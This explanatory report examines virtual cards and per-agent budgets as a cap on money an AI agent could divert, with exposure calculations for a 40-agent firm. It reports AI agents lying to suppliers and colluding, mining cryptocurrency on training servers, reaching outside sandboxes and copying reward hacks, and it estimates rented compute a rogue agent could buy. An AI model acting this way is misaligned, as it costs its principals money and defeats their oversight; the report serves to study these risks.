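# Virtual cards and per-agent budgets as a limit on the resources an AI agent can divert

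## What are virtual cards and per-agent budgets, and how does a card payment work?

A virtual card is a payment card number without a physical card. Software usually creates it, and it has its own limits on how much it can spend, which merchants it can pay and how long it works. Banks have offered such numbers to shoppers since about 2000, and companies later began using them to pay suppliers. In 2026 several payment firms began to sell them for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking a trip or restocking a warehouse, without a person involved in each step. The company that sets an agent to work is its principal, and the spending power it gives the agent is delegated authority. A per-agent budget is the most that one agent may spend in a set period, and something outside the agent enforces it.

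The payments company Stripe publishes a guide, *Issuing for agents*, for businesses that give cards to agents. In its worked example, an agent labelled agent_fulfillment_01 is handling customer order 8821 and tries to pay $99 to a supplier, Acme Supplies of San Francisco. Suppose the item is a keyboard. The agent enters the card's number, expiry date and security code at Acme's online checkout, as a person would.

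### From checkout to settlement

Acme's checkout sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, the bank or processor that collects card payments for a merchant. The acquirer passes a request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, and the network forwards it to the issuer, the bank or platform that provides the card. According to Cross River's *Card transaction flow*, an issuing bank's account of the process, the network finds the issuer by the bank identification number in the card number.

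The issuer then approves or declines the payment, and this decision is the authorisation. In the simplest case, according to Stripe's *Card authorization explained*, the issuer checks that the card is valid and that the account has enough money or credit. The answer travels back along the same route with an approval code or an error code. The process takes a few seconds at most. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), a tutorial for Federal Reserve analysts, reports that Mastercard put its network's average response time at 130 milliseconds.

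No money has moved yet. The issuer places a hold on $99, so that the company cannot spend the same money twice, and waits for the capture, which is the merchant's claim for the money. Merchants usually send their approved sales to the acquirer in a batch at least once a day. The acquirer submits the batch for clearing, in which the network sorts the records by issuer and works out what each bank owes or is due. The issuer's money then goes to the acquirer in settlement, and Acme gets its credit. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* puts the normal gap between authorisation and capture at 24 hours, though hotels, airlines and car-hire firms may take up to 31 days.

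Herbst-Murphy explains that in the United States, a payment with a PIN carries the authorisation and the claim in a single message. An agent at an online checkout enters no PIN, so the authorisation comes first and the claim comes later. The spending rules apply only to the authorisation.

According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe checks at authorisation whether the balance behind the company's cards is sufficient, whether the card is active and whether the company's spending rules allow the charge. It declines the charge immediately if any check fails. If they all pass, the company's own software, if it has set any up, makes the final decision. Nobody repeats these checks at capture. A capture on an approved authorisation always succeeds, and the sum captured can differ from the sum authorised. According to Marqeta's *Card program clearing and settlement*, an issuer that objects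 to a claim must still honour it and can only contest it afterwards by chargeback, a request through the network to reverse the payment.

The issuer also knows very little about the sale it approves. Mastercard signs contracts only with banks, as Herbst-Murphy describes. Acquirers sign up the merchants, and issuers look after the cardholders. The issuer therefore holds the company's card rules but knows the merchant only from the request. In Stripe's sample, the request contains a name, a city, a country, an amount and a four-digit business code. It doesn't mention the keyboard, so the issuer would have received the same request if the agent had put something else worth $99 in the basket.

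### From disposable numbers to cards by API

The first virtual cards protected shoppers from thieves. American Express introduced a disposable card number in September 2000, according to DebtSmart. *Amex Plays Hide 'N Seek Online*, a Bank Technology News article that went to press just before the launch, describes a temporary number that replaces the real one at checkout, so the shop never sees the real number. An early US patent, *User-Specified credit card system*, covers one-time numbers whose user chooses the expiry date and credit limit.

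The bank MBNA went further with ShopSafe, a service it offered to 45 million cardholders. BankTech reported that a customer could choose a card number that worked once or an ongoing number for one merchant, and could set a spending limit for that site. Software from Orbiscom, a Dublin firm, matched each temporary number to the real account, an idea Orbiscom marketed as the "controlled payment number". ShopSafe already offered most of the restrictions that firms now advertise for agents.

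Few shoppers used them. On average, only about 10% of the cardholders registered at the websites of Orbiscom's 19 clients used the numbers, according to Digital Transactions. Digital Transactions also reported that American Express closed its service after four years, at a time when the card networks were backing a rival way to secure online purchases. But three large issuers, MBNA, Discover and Citibank, were still selling Orbiscom's technology under their own brand names in June 2005, according to American Banker's *Substitute card numbers protect online shoppers* (2005).

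An Orbiscom executive said there had never been any fraud on a transaction that used a controlled payment number. That claim concerned outsiders who steal a number. The limit protected the honest customer who set it. An agent's principal needs a limit that also holds against whoever is using the card, and Orbiscom's record doesn't show whether controlled payment numbers provide one.

Companies also found an accounting use for the numbers, which the patent application *Business-to-business commerce using financial transaction numbers* (2003) describes. American Express sells a similar service, vPayment, which assigns each transaction a virtual card with a preset amount and date range, partly to make accounts easier to reconcile.

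The next step was to let programs order the cards. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that one program can send to another, and with a card-issuing API a company's software can create a card in the middle of a task. According to Stripe's *How Issuing works*, partner banks and the Visa and Mastercard networks provide the infrastructure, and the company pays money into an "Issuing balance" that all its cards draw on. If the balance runs out, Stripe declines the charge whatever the card's own limit. The financial technology firm Mercury announced similar commands in *Cards API now available*, which let a program issue a virtual card, set its spending limit and change its status.

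A spend-management platform issues company cards and enforces budgets, approval rules and receipt requirements. One such platform is Ramp, whose tools cover expense management, corporate cards, supplier bills and spending controls, according to The Paypers' *Ramp, Visa expand collaboration on agentic AI payments and corporate spend automation*. In August 2026 Mercury launched another, which declines over-budget charges at the point of sale and can freeze an employee's card until the employee supplies a missing receipt.

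### The settings on a card

A merchant category code, or MCC, is a four-digit code for a merchant's type of business. Card networks use the codes to sort merchants by industry, as Visa explains. The codes come from an international standard, ISO 18245 (second edition, ISO 2023). Vets have 0742, for instance, and heating contractors 1711, though each acquirer can categorise merchants differently, according to Fiserv's *Merchants Category Codes*. Acme's code in the Stripe example, 5045, is for computer equipment.

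A category lock limits a card to merchants with certain category codes, or blocks merchants with certain codes. In Stripe's example, a company gives a travel-booking agent a card that allows only airlines and hotels, and Stripe declines charges from any other kind of merchant, including restaurants. Companies can instead list categories to block, or apply the same kind of rule to the merchant's country, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*. Stripe offers rules on individual merchant IDs only in private preview.

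The company sets limits on amounts separately. The example card has a ceiling of $100 per authorisation and $1,000 a month, so it would approve the $99 keyboard and nine more purchases at that price in the same month, but decline the eleventh. The monthly ceiling is a velocity limit, which caps the number or total value of charges in a period. Stripe starts each day, week or month at midnight UTC. A company can apply a limit to particular categories, but this doesn't block spending in others. In Stripe's example, a card with a limit of $40 a week for fast food can still be used at other kinds of shop unless the company adds a lock.

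If a company sets no limits on a new card, Stripe limits its spending to $500 a day. No single authorisation may exceed $10,000 unless Stripe's support staff lift the cap.

Stripe also attaches every card to a cardholder, and a limit on the cardholder, such as $3,000 a month in Stripe's example, covers all of that holder's cards together. If a company registers one cardholder per agent, this limit is a per-agent budget rather than a per-card one, because issuing another card to the same cardholder doesn't raise it. Where a card's limit and its cardholder's limit overlap, the stricter one applies. A replacement card shares the limit of the card it replaces.

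A single-use card is a virtual card that stops working after one purchase or a short time. In Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, a company sets the number of payments a card can make, and once the card reaches it, Stripe cancels the card and declines every later authorisation. Only approved authorisations above $1 count, so if a single-use card is declined at $25 and then approved at $10, the $10 payment uses it up. Merchants often test whether a card works by sending a charge of $1 or less that they never collect, and Stripe allows one such test on a single-use card before the real purchase. This control doesn't limit the size of a payment, so a single-use card with no amount limit can make one large payment.

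### The live approval request

The company cannot use fixed rules like these to check whether a purchase is part of the agent's task. For that check, it can have Stripe send an approval request to its software while the merchant waits. The request includes the merchant's details, the amount and any notes the company attached when it created the card. For order 8821, the notes give the agent's label, the order number and the merchant the agent may pay, supplier_acme. Stripe only passes the notes along, so the company has to compare them with the merchant's name.

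The company's software can approve or decline the payment, and with some merchants it can approve part of the sum. Another company, Increase, gives its customers much the same choice, according to its *Real-time decisions* documentation. Stripe gives the software two seconds to reply. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* explains that if the software misses this deadline, Stripe approves or declines the payment according to a setting the company chose beforehand. If the company never connected any software, Stripe approves any payment that has passed the fixed rules. So a company that leaves the timeout setting on "approve" has only its fixed rules to rely on whenever its server is down.

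Stripe suggests using those two seconds to check that the merchant matches the task, the amount fits the order, the agent has not attempted an unusual number of purchases, and nothing resembles known fraud. For the fraud check, Stripe supplies a risk score and the results of comparing the billing address and security code, and it treats a low score with matching details as a signal to approve. These signals are of little use against an agent misusing its own card, because they test whether the buyer has genuine card details, which the agent always has. The comparison with the order is the check that bears on the agent's conduct, and its reliability depends on the notes the company wrote and the rule it coded.

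### Agent cards in 2026

Stripe's product for agents, which launched on 29 April 2026 according to sysdesign-wiki's *Stripe Issuing*, is a kit of these parts. A company using it decides how to combine them and can give its agent a single-use card, a substitute credential tied to a particular seller, or an agent token, which is a substitute card number that Visa or Mastercard ties to one agent and one card. Stripe also used the kit to build a finished service for consumers, a wallet for agents in its Link app. According to Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the agent sends the person a spend request with its reasons and gets a one-time card only after the person approves the request in the app. Stripe requires this approval every time for now, but plans to let people set limits within which an agent can buy without asking.

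Ramp ties each card to one purchase. In Ramp's *Agent Cards*, the agent picks a fund, which is a pot of money with its own policy, and requests a card when it is ready to buy. Ramp creates a new number for one merchant, capped at the requested amount, which expires after the first authorisation or after 12 hours, whichever comes first. Ramp blocks thirteen merchant categories, including betting, securities brokers and "quasi cash" merchants, which sell near-equivalents of money. The cards do not yet work for subscriptions or usage-based bills. The design protects well against theft, because a stolen number would be useless or nearly useless. It restricts the agent less than it appears to, because the merchant and the amount on the card come from the agent's own request. The limits that the agent does not choose are the fund's ceiling, the company's permissions and Ramp's blocked list. After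 the purchase, the same agent files the receipt, the memo and the accounting code, so the person who later reviews the spending starts from paperwork that the agent prepared. Ramp's audit log does attribute the charge to the agent.

Mercury gives the agent a standing card. A person creates it in Mercury's app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit, and the agent fetches the number, expiry date and security code whenever it needs them, according to Mercury's *Agent cards*. The agent cannot raise the limit or unfreeze the card. Nobody has to approve each purchase, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported, and the company can restrict the merchants and categories. The sample card in Mercury's instructions expires in July 2031, whereas Ramp's cards last 12 hours. A long-lived card suits subscriptions and advertising accounts, where the same merchant charges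 repeatedly, but once the agent has fetched the number, the number stays in the company's own systems and with its AI provider for the life of the card. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said that customers had "already been manually issuing our virtual cards to agents" before the product existed, so their realistic alternative to an agent card was an ordinary one with fewer controls.

Corpay, a business payments company, announced its version in July 2026. *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that approved agents can generate virtual cards within the controls that the company already applies to such cards. The product is meant both for agents working under a person's direction and for machine-to-machine payments. By November, Sunrate had joined Ramp, Mercury and Corpay in offering cards for agents, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents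 the Company Card* (2026). Finance chiefs were more cautious than the vendors. In PYMNTS's research, 52% would let autonomous AI recommend changes to the timing of payments or to cash holdings, but fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets.

Mercury makes the strongest promise of these firms. It says its controls together "cap your maximum exposure", meaning the most a company could lose before someone notices and stops it, even with a "compromised or out-of-control agent". On the same page, Mercury holds the customer responsible for how its agent uses the card, just as a company is responsible for what an employee buys. Customers can still dispute charges as usual, but the process for stolen card details covers misuse by an outside party, not by the customer's own agent. The customer is therefore likely to bear any loss within the limit.

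A misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its principal does not share, does not need to steal a card number because it already has a working card and permission to use it. Diversion means using entrusted money or resources for a purpose the principal did not authorise, and the issuer can approve a diverted $99 payment as readily as a legitimate one. The remaining question is how much a spending cap guarantees against such an agent.

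## Have AI agents misused money or resources entrusted to them?

AI agents have lost money by mistake, given it away when people pressured them, and used a company's computers for a purpose nobody had authorised. The cause matters when judging a spending cap. An agent that makes a mistake doesn't hide it, and the loss is often below the limit. A person who manipulates an agent can cause a larger loss, but must be able to reach the agent. A misaligned agent could keep making purchases that the card's rules allow until the budget runs out.

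### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI safety, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They put Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge and nicknamed it Claudius. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, messaged customers on Slack and emailed wholesalers. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

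Claudius lost much of the money through mistakes. When staff began asking for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of them to sell at a loss. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. That mistake could have had the same effect as theft, and a cap on the shop's spending wouldn't have caught it, because the cap would not apply to incoming payments.

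The shop did not make money, and employees added to its losses by talking Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When one of them questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claudius said it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree.

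Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check costs and delivery times before quoting. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents ran on the same model, which is a reason to doubt any approval step in which one agent signs off on another's spending. Cash's bookkeeping was also unreliable. One message reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000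 and gave the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

Staff kept finding ways to manipulate the agents. A product engineer proposed fixing the January price of onions in advance. Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, a total of $260, under which the shop would pay the difference if the market price rose. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shop's liability had no limit, and at $2 a pound it would have owed $540. A card limit does not restrict what an agent can promise in a contract. Another employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had been elected the real chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control.

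In phase two, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers directly, so that a person would check every purchase. Project Vend is therefore good evidence of what an agent will agree to, but weaker evidence of what it would do alone with a card. Neither account describes Claudius taking anything for itself.

### Vending-Bench and the real shops

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, Vending-Bench. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, each model in the second edition starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt after missing ten days' fees. The model finds suppliers and negotiates by email, and its instructions stress that it should maximise profit and that payments are irreversible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, says that a run lasts one simulated year, that some suppliers are hostile, and that the headline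 score averages five runs.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing simulated vending machines on the same street and let them email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished first, with an average balance of $11,182, about 22 times the starting sum. It broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs but still underperformed, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence.

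The models cheated rivals and suppliers, but they did not divert money, because the proceeds went into the balance they were instructed to increase. A real company could still face serious trouble for this conduct, since price-fixing between competitors is illegal. The lying also affects how far a company can trust an agent's paperwork, because an agent that lies to suppliers for its principal's benefit is able to write a false receipt note. The benchmark is a poor test of whether an agent would lie to its principal. The score is the final balance, so a model that sent money somewhere it shouldn't would look like a bad trader.

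Andon Labs has since moved to real premises, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists collusion, lying, power-seeking and openness to manipulation among the problems revealed in these deployments. Distill Intelligence reports that one of the agents, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor (between $4,000 and $5,000) in sales and took a loss on one event to gain exposure. A human manager might have made the same choice. Unless the agent has been given a publicity budget, it's hard to say whether such a loss is misuse or judgement.

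### Mining on the training servers

The closest recorded case to an AI agent diverting resources involved computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team using Alibaba's cloud, describes the training of ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which software scores the agent's attempts at a task and strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

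Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers being used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The training team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the alerts' timestamps with its own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. The team concluded that the agent, without being instructed to in any task, had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training and opened a remote-access connection to an outside address.

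It is still unclear why this happened. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of letting an agent use tools freely under reinforcement learning, but doesn't show how mining could have helped the agent score on any task. In its account of the incident, the team also doesn't say how much was mined, for how long or where the coins went, so a reader can't tell who stood to gain. A more mundane possibility is that the agent unknowingly ran mining software hidden in one of the public code repositories the team used to build many of its tasks, which would have left a similar trail. However, the team drew on popular, well-maintained repositories and describes the agent as acting on its own initiative, which makes this less likely. The commands themselves would probably settle the question, but the account doesn't include them.

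The team's first warning came from a firewall outside the training system. The training results had shown no sign of trouble. A spending limit on a payment card would not have helped, because the agent used hardware time that the company already had.

### Do agents stay within their authority?

Laboratories now test whether agents misuse resources, mostly with software access instead of money. An agent often works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. Anthropic's testers deliberately weaken the sandbox, give the agent a routine task, and leave something outside that would help it finish. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of these cases, but misuse what they find far less often than earlier models did.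 Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, reduce how often the models reach outside by up to 96%.

A narrower measure is how often a model uses credentials or files from outside the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026, Help Net Security) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%. This is the closest published analogue to an agent that finds someone else's card number and pays with it. The rate fell more than twelvefold between two models from the same company, so a finance team that has tested one model knows little about the next.

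Some AI agents have also overreached outside simulations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connection on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

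When Anthropic recreated those conditions, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. That looks more like a mistaken belief than an ambition, although Anthropic is cautious about how well a simulation predicts real conduct. An agent could make the same kind of mistake with payments if it mistook a live card for a test card.

In ordinary use the rates are much lower. In its account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports overreach in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and says the overreach was aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any independent goal. An agent that overspends to finish its task still exceeds its authority, but a cap is well suited to stopping it because the agent gains nothing by spreading out its purchases to avoid notice.

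### Cheating that spreads between agents

A company with ten agents might give each its own budget, assuming they won't all divert money at once. Suppose each has $1,000 a month and a 7% chance of diverting all of it, independently of the others. The expected loss is $700 a month, and five or more agents would divert their budgets in the same month only about once every 3,200 months.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives reason to doubt that agents misbehave independently of one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents were told not to cheat the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, marked as accepted or rejected.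 Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

No one has shown that spending works the same way. If it did, one diverted payment that the other nine agents could see had been approved would lead eight or nine of them to follow, and the loss would be about $9,500 of the $10,000. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, he planted the first cheat in most experiments, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival.

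In a shared expense record, an issuer's approval means only that a charge fitted the rules, but other agents could read it as permission, as Vaid's agents often did with the "accepted" label. Catching the cheat afterwards helped only partly. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, and when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one cheated anyway. Starting a fresh agent worked better. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes and 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. A company could therefore start a new agent for each purchasing task and keep its agents from reading one another's charges, though this would make coordination harder.

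### No known case of card diversion

No public case appears to show an AI agent deliberately diverting money from a payment card. This is some evidence that agents don't do so often and blatantly, since a clear example would attract attention, but it is weak evidence about subtler diversion. The record is short because firms began selling cards for agents only in 2026. A diverted payment can also pass both the issuer's checks and a later review based on the agent's own paperwork, and a company that discovered one would have little reason to publicise it.

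If observers watched a group of agents closely enough to catch every diversion and saw none, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below roughly three divided by the number of agents. For 10,000 agents, that would be 0.03%. The lack of reported diversions so far sets no such bound, because neither the number of agents with cards nor the share of diversions that a company would notice is known.

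## How much could an agent divert if every control worked?

Nobody knows how often AI agents divert money, and spending caps appeal to finance teams largely because they work without that information. Suppose every control works as its issuer describes: no charge exceeds its limit, no agent obtains a second card, and every merchant has the right category code. A misaligned agent could still divert some money, and we can calculate how much.

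### The case for caps

An issuer enforces a cap by comparing the amount requested with the amount left. Staff could talk Claudius into discounts, but the issuer's software doesn't take reasons into account. A company can therefore decide in advance how much it is prepared to lose. With a cap of $2,000 a month, it loses at most that much each month, whether the agent is confused, manipulated by a fraudster or pursuing aims of its own. The cap also covers models that nobody has tested yet, whereas one model's behavioural test results are weak evidence about its successor.

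People in the payments industry make the same argument in terms of permission. "AI agents may not need money; they need permission to spend it," according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026). The company's treasury would hold the cash centrally, and the agent would receive only the authority to create approved obligations. Ryan Taylor of WEX, a payments company, argues in PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026) that programmable controls like those on virtual cards could solve one of the hardest problems with AI agents. Jamison (2026), in *The Biggest Risk in Agentic Commerce Is Unauthorized Autonomous Spend*, expects businesses that treat autonomous spending as a controls problem to be better placed to use it responsibly. Neither man is neutral, since WEX and Jamison's company, Extend, both sell virtual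 cards, but the arithmetic behind a cap is still sound.

The first of those PYMNTS articles also lists what the controls should establish at the moment of payment: the agent's identity, its limits, whom it may pay, the purpose, and the payment route. A card's settings can enforce the limits and, with some precision, restrict which merchants the agent pays, but they can't specify a purpose.

### Within the limit, outside the authority

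PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) shows that an agent can stay within its spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. In its example, a company approves the renewal of a contract with a named supplier, but its agent finds a cheaper quote and buys from another seller. The charge is below the card's limit, but the company never authorised it. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* describes an agent that books a non-refundable flight for the wrong date without going over its budget.

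Neither agent needs to be misaligned to make its mistake. A live approval check could catch the first mistake if the card's notes named the supplier, but it would approve the flight because the airline is correct.

Diversion at an approved merchant is harder to see than either. Bacudo reports that Corpay aims its agent card partly at advertising. An agent allowed to spend $2,000 a month at one advertising platform could use $100 of it to promote something its principal has no interest in. The platform would charge the usual card under its usual name and category. Someone who looked at the advertisements could spot the problem at once, but the issuer receives no information about them.

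Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for purchases by agents, creates records that can show what information each participant received if someone disputes a transaction. According to the article's headline, these records don't help when the agent buys something its owner didn't approve. Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, told Fortune that the key is to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, and that part of the answer is to bring people back in so that they can refuse. This approval step is a separate control from a spending cap, and his answer suggests that he doesn't consider a budget enough by itself.

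### The exposure formula

For agents whose caps are renewed every period, a company's exposure is a sum:

If every control worked, an agent could still divert up to its spending cap in each budget period until it was detected. Its exposure is its cap multiplied by the number of periods before detection, and total exposure is the sum of these amounts across all agents.

A company-wide cap adds a second ceiling, equal to the cap multiplied by the number of periods until someone detects the last diverting agent. The company's exposure can't exceed the smaller of the two ceilings. On Stripe, the prepaid balance behind all of a company's cards can serve as this cap if nothing refills it automatically.

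Stripe's monthly limits reset at the start of each calendar month, so an agent that diverts money across two months can use up two limits. If it begins on 20 November and is still undetected on 2 December, a $2,000 monthly limit permits a loss of $4,000 in 13 days. A daily limit of $67, which allows about the same spending over a month, would hold the loss to $871. It would also decline the $99 keyboard, so shortening the period to reduce exposure will block some honest purchases.

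The formula gives an upper bound, which an agent could reach only by doing none of its work. If 40 warehouses received no stock for a month, someone would probably notice. The amount an agent can divert unnoticed is mostly the difference between its cap and what its job requires. An agent with a monthly cap of $2,000 and genuine costs of $1,500 could divert $500 every month while every legitimate order still arrived. Setting the budget close to observed need reduces this gap but leaves less room for a busy month.

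### A firm with 40 agents

A firm with 40 agents, each capped at $2,000 a month, has a total exposure of $80,000 for each month that passes before detection.

If the agents divert 5% of the $80,000 monthly total and nobody notices for six months, the firm loses 5% × $80,000 × 6, or $24,000. If they divert everything and the firm stops them after one month, it loses $80,000. The second case requires all 40 agents to misbehave together, which would be very unlikely if agents acted independently, but Vaid's programming agents often copied one another's cheating. The worst case over six months is a loss of $480,000, which assumes that nobody at the firm checks the spending.

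The 5% could come from each of the 40 agents diverting $100 a month, about the price of one keyboard, or from two agents diverting their whole budgets. The total is the same, but two agents that deliver nothing are much easier to find than 40 that each buy one odd item.

Tighter caps do little to limit the first pattern. If the firm capped its total monthly card spending at $50,000, the worst possible monthly loss would fall from $80,000 to $50,000. But the $24,000 loss wouldn't change as long as total spending, honest and diverted, stayed below the new cap. Halving every agent's cap to $1,000 would still leave room to divert $100.

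Faster detection reduces losses from both patterns. Suppose the average purchase is $100, so the firm sees 800 charges a month, 40 of them diverted. Each month a reviewer picks 20 charges at random and asks the intended recipient of each purchase what arrived and why the firm needed it. The chance that the sample includes at least one diverted charge is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. On average the firm would catch the diversion in its second month, after losing around $6,200, and the chance of missing it for six months in a row would be about one in 470. If the reviewer recognised only half of the diverted charges, the average loss would be about $10,000.

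A firm that loses 5% for six months almost certainly isn't checking what purchases are for. Many firms concentrate their checks on other payments. PYMNTS reports that 57% of surveyed finance chiefs required two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments, while 61% of firms in another study reserved real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments. A $100 card purchase is unlikely to count as high-value or high-risk, and it would pass an identity check anyway because the right agent would be using the right card.

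### What the money would buy in computing power

Converting a dollar figure into computing power helps show what a misaligned agent could do with the money, because an AI system that wanted to run outside its developer's control would need chips. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether agents beyond anyone's control could earn money, rent chips and run more copies of themselves. One of its examples was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. METR estimated that agents with 5% of that market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

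Prices have moved since then. Rental prices are usually quoted for the H100, an Nvidia chip that many data centres use to run AI models. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The two measures use different data and can't be compared directly, but together they give a reasonable range. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, was charging $2.65 an hour on 28 November.

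At $2.74 an hour, an H100 running all month costs about $2,000, so each agent's budget would pay for one chip. The $24,000 loss would pay for one chip for a year, and the $80,000 loss for 40 chips for a month.

*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026 by Ornn, a firm that tracks chip rents, estimates the cost of running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on rented H100s. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, and its developer can't cut off access to downloaded copies as it could with a closed model. It is also small enough to run on a single H100. The paper puts the cost under ordinary serving conditions at $0.64 per million output tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes. If the chip were always full, the cost would be $0.27.

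| Diversion | Amount | H100-hours at $2.74 | H100-hours at $3.53 | Output of gpt-oss-120b at $0.64 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's whole budget, one month | $2,000 | 730 | 570 | 3.1 billion tokens |
| 5% of all 40 budgets, six months | $24,000 | 8,760 | 6,800 | 37.5 billion tokens |
| All 40 budgets, one month | $80,000 | 29,200 | 22,700 | 125 billion tokens |
| All 40 budgets, six months | $480,000 | 175,200 | 136,000 | 750 billion tokens |

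At an assumed 50 tokens a second, 37.5 billion tokens would keep about 24 copies of the model generating text continuously for a year. The $80,000 would pay for about 950 copies for a month. These estimates are generous because agents spend much of their computing time rereading long records of their own work, which the assumed speed doesn't account for, and because Ornn's costs cover only the chips.

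How long the money lasts depends more on the choice of model than on the exact rent. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 are much more capable and generally much larger. A model that needed eight H100s would cost $21.92 an hour to run at the October price. The $24,000 would run it for about 1,095 hours, or 46 days, and the $80,000 for about 3,650 hours, or five months.

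The same money may buy more tokens on older chips. Ornn estimates that gpt-oss-120b costs $0.29 per million tokens on the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020. That is less than half the cost on the H100, so $24,000 would buy about 83 billion tokens. Ornn cautions that this comparison combines measurements from different third-party setups.

All these figures will date quickly. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Spheron. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes how chip rents rose over 2026 while token prices plunged, partly because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. As the year went on, a diverted dollar therefore bought less time on a rented chip but more text from a company that sells access to its models. Rents may have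 begun to fall by around the end of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply.

The amounts an agent could divert from one firm are tiny compared with those in METR's scenario. The 5% diversion is $48,000 a year, so reaching even $200 million a year would take more than 4,000 such firms, all failing to notice. A year's use of a single chip could still matter to an agent whose only goal was to keep one copy of a model running where its principal couldn't see it.

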